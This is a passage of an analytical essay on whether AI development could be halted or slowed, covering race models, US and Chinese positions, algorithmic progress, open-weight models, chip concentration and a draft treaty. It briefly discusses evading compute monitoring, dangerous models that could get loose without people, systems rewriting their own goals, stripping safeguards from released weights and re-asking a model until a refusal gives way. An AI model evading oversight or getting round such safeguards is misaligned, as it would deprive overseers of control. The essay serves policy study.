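| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Two teams take full precautions here if they don't know how close they are to each other, because neither can tell whether cutting a corner would make a difference. If they know they are nearly level, they can see that it would.

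There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams lower the danger, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak and reckless. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everything about each other can be safer than teams that know only about themselves.

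In the model, the dangerous information is about how capable a rival is, so the model does not imply that rivals should keep everything secret. In an assurance game, each side needs to know whether its rival is racing at all, and that knowledge can prevent a race. An inspector might discover both kinds of information at once. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy could make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. Their model is of limited use for judging whether anyone can stop AI, because it gives no team the option of staying out.

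Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, qualify the model by having two states choose between pausing and racing. A state that pauses takes full precautions. A state that races moves faster but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe victory at 1 and the harm from losing control at C, and stress that C can exceed 1, which the earlier model did not allow. Raising C has exactly the same effect as lowering enmity in the earlier model, so this is less of a change than it seems. The more important change is that a state can no longer reduce its precautions slightly. It has to either pause or race, so its choice can depend on trust.

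If two states are evenly matched and each would get nothing if the other won, the paper's formulas imply, on its main settings, that both will race if C is below about 1.6 and that each will pause whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9. Between those values they are in an assurance game, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If the states are less certain what it takes to build superintelligence, the two thresholds can fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither can count on winning by racing. A state that is well ahead may pause while the other races to catch up.

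Roussel and colleagues think that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume, because fear of losing control of AI is growing. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. These are good evidence that people are worried, but they don't reliably indicate what a government would give up as a result. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

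The model's "moratorium" is also milder than the name suggests. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, but more safely. The result therefore supports slow, careful development more than a permanent halt.

### What developers stand to gain

Companies' incentive to keep developing AI is largely financial. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, and a forecast from the same year of $200 billion in annual private investment. Much of the larger sum would go to the people and businesses that use AI, so it is a poor guide to what any one developer could earn, but it helps explain why governments are reluctant to interfere. Chinese companies are also spending heavily. According to Roussel and colleagues, the head of Alibaba announced more than $53 billion of investment toward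 superintelligence shortly after thousands of people had signed a call to prohibit it.

A developer can also earn a lot before it wins the race. If a racer in the two-player game makes 20 from selling its latest models, and keeps that money whether or not a disaster follows, the risk at which a developer would stop racing against a restrained rival rises from 10% to 14%. Investors add to the pressure. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market flotations, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. But OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its work on safety, so financial incentives do not determine every decision.

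Altman wrote in the same month that safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs but are worth it. By the end of November he was saying that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Outsiders cannot easily check how much the slowdown hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and a company has an interest in presenting its own restraint as a sacrifice. Still, his statement fits the assumption in all these models that precautions slow a developer down.

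The people who run these companies may also have personal reasons to hurry. A reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that for someone alive now, getting superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who thought this way might accept a risk that would be absurd for a country, which will probably outlive its current citizens.

### The argument from China

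When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, American officials answered that China would benefit. President Trump objected that a slowdown would let China catch up. He said the United States was ahead, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*). On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026) relayed both remarks from Reuters in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

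Like Amodei's point about authoritarian states, these arguments count only against stopping alone. In the game's terms, the three men were describing the best response to a player who races. China may not be racing in the relevant sense. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though its companies compete hard in AI generally.

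Chinese commentators distrust the Americans just as much. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans always assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. Qi also cites a Stanford report that found a performance gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. If that is right, the two countries are hostile rivals, almost level and well informed about each other, a situation that is especially dangerous in both *Racing to the Precipice* and the later model.

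At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Chinese advisers gave different reasons for not slowing down. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* summarised the South China Morning Post's report of their remarks. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, instead of powerful people with vested interests. In the reported remarks, neither said that slowing down would give the United States the lead.

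They were open to some limits, however. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. People who want a halt are most afraid of similar systems, although Gao would presumably draw the line elsewhere. Gong wanted compulsory reporting of accidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that developers might not know in advance that a model would cross the limits they had set for it. If he is right, a rule like Gao's would be hard to apply in time. The three men advise and study the government and do not speak for it, but their remarks give no reason to think that Beijing would refuse a narrow agreement.

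### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions usually used to justify a race to superintelligence imply that racing is a mistake. For the sake of argument, they grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power. They also grant that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence would mean.

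If governments understand it, they reply, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps hoping to keep the war small. If China did not grasp what was happening, the United States would avoid this danger, but it would also have no Chinese rival to race against. The United States could try to hide the project, but its size would make that very hard. Or China might refrain from attacking because it thought it could win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the work, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

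A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built, and Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it would be to fail. They argue that one country could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, because rivals would otherwise keep up, and that sudden improvement would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control it. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would hold overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which might end democracy in a country that had joined the race to protect it.

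A government that fears losing control of superintelligence could still decide to build it. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese domination as at least as bad as losing control, it will build. If inspections could bring the chance of China building it below 10%, the same government would prefer to wait.

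Katzke and Futerman therefore regard the race as an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too. This low threshold helps explain why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections could be enough.

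The argument's weakest assumption is that governments understand the danger. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. They think this makes a preventive war less likely, but it also makes governments more likely to underestimate the risk of losing control. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless, unless perhaps it became obvious that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

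Katzke and Futerman can answer that a government which does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to race towards it. But a government may expect AI to bring great military and economic power without expecting to lose control of it. For such a government, p is close to zero and racing is the obvious choice. A government may also want only a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman describe as the dominant aim in American politics. Trump, Johnson and Bessent all spoke of leading in AI without mentioning superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* does not show that this aim is self-defeating, though companies pursuing it may end up building superintelligence anyway.

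There is some evidence that leaders take the risk more seriously than this. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports that Li Qiang, China's premier, warned in June 2026 of growing risks of losing control of technology, and of serious consequences if regulation fell behind. He did not say how likely he thought a loss of control was, or what China would give up to prevent it, so an American president could learn only a little from the speech about whether China would hold back.

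## Dispersed research and the falling cost of building AI

Even if the United States and China trusted each other enough to stop developing AI, someone else might continue. Many people already know how to build it, and the cost of matching any given system keeps falling. Yudkowsky made an extreme version of this argument in 2001, when he predicted that a lone hacker in a basement would become able to build AI.

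A hacker could train a powerful model, which takes good methods and enough hardware, or get hold of one that somebody else has trained. Methods and trained models spread easily but hardware does not, which makes some ways of stopping AI much more practical than others.

### How fast the cost falls

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that need less compute to reach a given capability. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, a developer that needs 9,000 chips to train a model today could train an equally good one with 3,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. Once somebody publishes or leaks the methods, everyone else's costs fall too.

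The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a formula for how badly a language model predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error, N is its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. To allow for progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N with N·e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D with D·e^(h(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year and Y₀ a reference year, so that a newer model counts as larger than it is, and its data as more plentiful. They then fitted the rates g and h to real models. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about e^(g + h) each year. For models from 2012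 to 2023, that factor was about 3.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a simpler method on newer models, from 2023 to 2025, and gets much higher figures. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median slope is 16 times a year, while an average weighted toward the levels the author trusted more is about 60 times. The author forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

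Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, reviews these and other estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs and capabilities. A second paper of his, from 2025, used a statistical model of compute, capability and time. Its main estimate was a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 2 to 50 across different families of models. His best guess is now a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50, though he admits that his answer might change from day to day.

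A 10,000-fold fall is a useful yardstick, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. After a 10,000-fold fall, one chip could do in the same time what had taken 10,000. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, this takes ln(10,000)/ln(r) years:

| Fall in compute needed per year | Source of the estimate | Years for a 10,000-fold fall | Years for a 100,000-fold fall |
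|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Cheaper or faster chips would shorten all these times. A rogue company could also use more than one chip. If it had 100, a 100-fold fall would be enough, which would take 4.2 years at the slowest of these rates and 1.1 years at the fastest.

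### How far to trust the estimates

The uncertainty is even greater than the table suggests. With updated data, the 95% interval around the 2024 estimate runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, and a trend line fitted to a few models can give absurd results. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Ho points out that if progress continued at that pace for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

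The statistical models have their own problems. In one of his papers, Ho assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption might make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Developers also tune their AI models to do well on benchmarks (standard tests), which makes cheap new models look better than they are.

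Several estimates cluster near the bottom of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year and a study by Gundlach and colleagues that estimated about 3 times by tracking open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because a chief executive's guess, a calculation from prices and a formula for text prediction do not all measure the same thing.

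Whether a hacker in a basement could build advanced AI depends more on what the progress consists of. Ho thinks much of it may come from better data. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. This saves compute for whoever trains the small model, but someone must first train the large one. Distillation can therefore help outsiders catch up with the frontier, but not get past it.

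Some improvements also work much better on large machines. Ho describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a training run of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ it needed 26 times less. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations, closer to the size of serious modern training runs, gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. This is a bold extrapolation, since none of the experiments went beyond 10¹⁸ operations. But if it is roughly right, a large laboratory gained thousands of times more from the transformer than someone with a small computer. In that case, the last part of the fall, down to a single chip, would take more years than the table shows.

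### What a halt would do to the rate

The figures in the table assume researchers keep working as they do now. A halt that covered research would lengthen the times by an unknown amount, because nobody has observed what happens to algorithmic progress when most of the people and money leave. If restrictions slowed the yearly fall from 6-fold to 2-fold, for example, a 10,000-fold fall would take about 13 years instead of 5.

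Even a halt that covered only large training runs might slow research. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Researchers who could not run large experiments would have trouble telling which of their ideas worked. They would also have no new, larger models to distil. But Ho notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than improvements that depend on scale. People could keep collecting better data during such a halt.

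AI might also take over the research. A ban that relied on watching human researchers would then achieve little, and progress might become much faster. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent a runaway acceleration, but he gives roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year once AI has automated AI research. With that improvement, one chip could produce a model that now takes 100,000 chips.

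### Trained models

People don't need to wait for training to get cheaper if a company gives away a trained model. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters (also called weights), so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, research from August 2025 found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

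The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier than that. Epoch AI compared them with the best closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier measurement covering January 2023 to October 2025. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it might plausibly be as good. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

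The true lag is probably somewhat longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train them on. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though the outside companies that host open models for private testing may degrade them a little, which would exaggerate the difference. Leading companies also keep some of their most capable models to themselves, so the comparison excludes them.

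Cyberattack is one of the abilities people most want to keep from spreading, and open-weight models are only a little further behind closed models there than in other areas. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

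AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Later tests suggest that open models did not match it quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI together tested a newer Chinese model, which beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By October, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months.

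A model can be well behind the frontier and still do damage. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 created working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Running an open model is also cheap. A long run in one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but asking again usually worked.

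Well-funded companies trained all of these models on far more hardware than an individual could afford, though often on less than their closed rivals used. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI's compute figures imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much compute as OpenAI, although Epoch calls the figure for GPT-5 speculative. A halt that covered only the largest training runs might therefore miss the companies that give their models away, though there are few of them and governments know who they are.

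### Chips and data centres

The hardware for training frontier models is much less dispersed than the knowledge. A small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. As Barnett notes, only a handful of suppliers make the fast memory those chips need or the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so a country that lost access to these suppliers could not replace them quickly.

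Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It found that Google held the most, largely in chips it designed itself. The estimates omit some owners, so the real share may differ slightly.

The largest sites are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a large city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic at about 1,037 megawatts in November. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The same ranking gives 946 megawatts for Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives Colossus 2 1,246 megawatts, which would put it first, and computing power equal to 1.475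 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

China has no data centre of this size that outsiders know of. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But China's computing power could be spread over many smaller sites, and the 86 sites in Epoch's database account for only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

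Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If a government restrained only those five, the remaining compute would be more than enough for someone else to train a frontier model. But much of it belongs to the same large cloud companies, which rent it out, so a customer who wanted to use it for a banned training run would need a cloud company that did not notice or did not object.

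Skilled organisations are scarce as well. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years if China stopped too. They want a worldwide ban, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how much two countries could achieve without the rest. Even so, a couple of years is short compared with the decades they think a ban may need to last.

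### The lone programmer since 2001

Yudkowsky's hacker now has better computers than he could have bought in 2001, and much better methods. He is still far from the frontier, because the leading developers have been adding hardware faster than he can. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. He can run a model at home that would have been among the best in the world a year or so ago, because a large company trained it and chose to publish it.

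Stopping frontier development would therefore mean restraining a fairly small number of companies, whose largest machines inspectors could find. The number of lone programmers would hardly matter, at least for the first few years. But if a halt allowed research to continue, outsiders' costs would keep falling. By the estimates above, a single chip might be able to train models as good as today's best in two to ten years. If today's models are not yet dangerous enough to justify a halt, outsiders would have to surpass them to pose that danger, and the record of open-weight developers is mostly evidence of how fast they can match existing models.

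The claim that AI has spread too far to stop is correct for open-weight models that have already been released. AISI points out that once a developer has released a model's weights, people can remove its safeguards, copy it and run it on private machines where nobody can monitor it. Governments could forbid its use, but they could not find every copy. Anyone who wants to keep a particular ability from becoming widely available therefore has to act before a leading company develops it, or within the several months an open-weight model usually takes to catch up.

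## What a halt or a slowdown would require

A lasting halt would have to cover both the large machines that companies use to train frontier models and the research that makes it possible to train them on smaller ones. The most detailed plan for doing both is a treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025. They want to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They wrote out the treaty's articles, with a commentary, to give governments a starting point if they ever want a halt. They warn that their numbers are guesses.

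### A treaty against large training runs

Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A developer using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission and would have to let inspectors monitor the training. Anyone could freely train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. People could also keep using existing models, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ operations.

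These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum compute, and training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and guessing too high would be much worse than guessing too low. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so it helps that they would presume any developer who broke the limits was trying to build superintelligence.

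Inspectors can count chips more easily than operations, so the treaty also limits where people may keep chips. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would have to run continuously at full speed for two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. Very few private individuals own that many chips, so the rule would not affect ordinary people.

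Governments would first have to find the chips already sold. They could use sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them.

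Inspectors would also need to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or only running an existing one. At first they would probably have to do this on site. Engineers hope to build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips, but Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, writes that these have to get beyond prototypes and become secure enough to withstand attacks by states.

Counting chips would work for only a few years if research continued. Scher and colleagues use the slowest of the main estimates of algorithmic progress, in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, to stay equally sure that nobody was training a dangerous model, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Before long they would have to inspect home computers, which Scher and colleagues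 think might be impossible and would be wrong in any case. A single discovery could also bring several years of progress at once, with little warning.

The treaty therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the ban harder to verify. Engineers could still work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. In the monitored training runs, developers could use only methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could interview them regularly and encourage whistleblowers. Barnett adds that other countries might notice if a government recruited many of the best researchers into a secret programme.

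Limits on research are probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. Chips are easier to monitor because they have a physical location and need electricity, while a researcher can have a good idea anywhere. Inspectors could interview researchers to find out what their jobs are, but would struggle to learn what they had worked out and kept quiet about. Interviews would no longer help if AI systems became able to do the research themselves, because there would be no researchers to interview.

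### Who would enforce it, and at what cost

The United States and China would run the treaty together through an executive council, which other powerful countries might join later. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. This should make the treaty easier for both countries to accept, since neither would have to take orders from the other. But the council would have to approve surprise inspections, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The other would then have good reason to be suspicious, and would have to rely on its own satellites and intelligence, which the draft allows.

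Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the work by other means. Barnett writes that in extreme cases this might require military force. The threat of force might work against a small country, but neither the United States nor China could safely attack the other. Between those two, the treaty would depend mainly on each knowing that if it cheated, the other would resume developing AI too.

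Scher and colleagues admit that all this would have serious drawbacks. People would go without the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Governments could abuse the power to watch data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, a much greater danger to freedom. That is a good answer if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is many decades away, people would have to put up with the surveillance for a long time to avoid a distant danger.

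The treaty also lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI. A country that openly broke the treaty might therefore succeed before anyone could stop it. If governments instead scrapped the chips and the chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept.

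They believe the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but say governments do not yet want to. They therefore suggest starting with measures that build trust and make AI development less secret, and adding restrictions as support for them grows. Their confidence is a judgement, since nobody has tried to operate such a system. Still, it is hard to call a halt technically impossible when its most burdensome requirements are finding conspicuous data centres and keeping track of a few tens of thousands of researchers. Those requirements stay manageable only if the chips remain easy to find and the number of researchers remains small.

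### Which obstacles would be permanent

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all came to want to. He lists 15 developments in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lose control of hardware | | Existing chips spread too widely to find; too many places make new ones | Developers learn to evade monitoring |
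| Limits on training stop working | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI need much less training compute | Developers can train across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models exist | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; one that can survive without people gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI and supports it; power shifts among countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to enforce the rules |

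Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help substantially to build another model that could, or do either after somebody modified it. Under this definition, a model that could automate AI research would count even if it were otherwise harmless. Even if a company kept such a model private and promised to delete it, other countries could not be sure that every copy was gone. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, and developers routinely make many copies during training. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to monitor what people ran on their chips as well as what they trained, and a few chips might be enough to run it.

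Barnett's ratings are one researcher's opinion, but they suggest judging claims that AI cannot be stopped by how reversible the obstacles are. People who call a halt hopeless often point to politicians who refuse to slow down or countries that would never accept inspectors. Barnett rates refusals like these as reversible. Leaders can change their minds or be voted out. He thinks it is almost impossible to undo an advance in knowledge or get rid of a dangerous model, and people can create either without intending to make AI unstoppable.

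He also thinks nobody will be able to tell exactly when it has become too late. He therefore wants governments to act early by finding out where chips are, keeping chip-making in few hands, paying for research on monitoring, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China. One could use the same uncertainty to justify almost any precaution, however expensive. But these are fairly cheap, would not stop anyone from developing AI, and would be useful even to a government that never wanted a halt.

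That is partly because, as Barnett argues, governments would need largely the same machinery to slow AI as to halt it. A government that wants to stop large training runs, space them out or make developers use certain safety methods has to know who is training what. If it slows its own companies for long, it will also want proof that rival countries are doing the same. Someone who thinks the world could never verify a halt should therefore doubt that it could verify a worldwide slowdown. A slowdown might even be harder to check, because inspectors would have to decide which training runs are too large or too soon, rather than treating any large run as a violation as they could during a halt.

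The argument applies best to agreements between countries that distrust each other. Barnett accepts that a government that needs less certainty could rely on liability law or on companies' own reports. Within one country, officials could also supervise a handful of companies without tracking every chip. Countries give up less by slowing down than by stopping, so they might agree to inspections as part of a slowdown but refuse the same inspections as part of a halt.

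### How long each side could wait

If the United States or China caught the other cheating, its most credible response would be to resume its own work, which would help only if it discovered the cheating in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) tries to calculate how much time it would have.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances at a speed of a + δG. Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap between the countries, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the number of months the follower needs to catch up is:

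T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

In Gan's model, a follower that trails by six months takes longer than six months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. In the main example, copying provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start, and catching up takes 12 months. Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the rate of copying to match. The model therefore explains how a six-month lead could take a year to close, but it is not evidence that any real lead would.

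Suppose both countries agree to pause for three years, but the follower secretly resumes before the pause ends. Gan assumes that both keep adding chips during the pause, so that their compute doubles every six months and the speed of the follower's own research doubles every year. A follower that cheats at the beginning takes 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen AI. If it cheats after two years, it takes only 5.74 months. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time, so the agreement becomes more fragile the longer it lasts, even if both countries comply.

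Gan puts a value on each outcome to work out when an agreement to pause would break down. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't find out in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other does find out in time, it resumes development too, and both get 1.0. Compared with keeping the agreement, a cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so cheating brings no expected gain if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

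Monitoring that would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month has a chance of 1 − e^(−mw) of discovering it within w months. As the catch-up time gets shorter, the countries therefore need a higher m, and in the example each pays 27 times m for it. But neither will pay more than 1.5, because that is all it gains from pausing together instead of racing. Gan's formulas give these costs:

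| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18.9 | 6.89 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

On these numbers, the countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months, or for 25.5 months if the follower also promises to do as much safety research as the leader and the leader can verify this. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it for 31.8 months. They can't reach an agreement at all if monitoring costs twice as much, or if the follower has as much compute as the leader, since the follower would then catch up in 4.4 months.

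These dates are unreliable as forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the main values in the example, and moderate changes to them alter the result completely. For instance, Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe if only one country advances. If the countries believed the chance was above 34%, the same formulas imply that cheating would not benefit them even if nobody was watching. The prisoner's dilemma would then become an assurance game, as happens in the two-developer game when the danger rises above 10%.

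An agreement would also be harder to reach if the leader insisted on a lower chance of successful cheating. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Enough monitoring to keep its chance of success below 10% would impose a burden of about 5.2 on each country even on the first day, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. A government that feared for its survival might well insist on that much monitoring.

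Gan also assumes that being overtaken, even briefly, is disastrous. In one of the paper's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits for the whole three years. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen AI, but the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps militarily.

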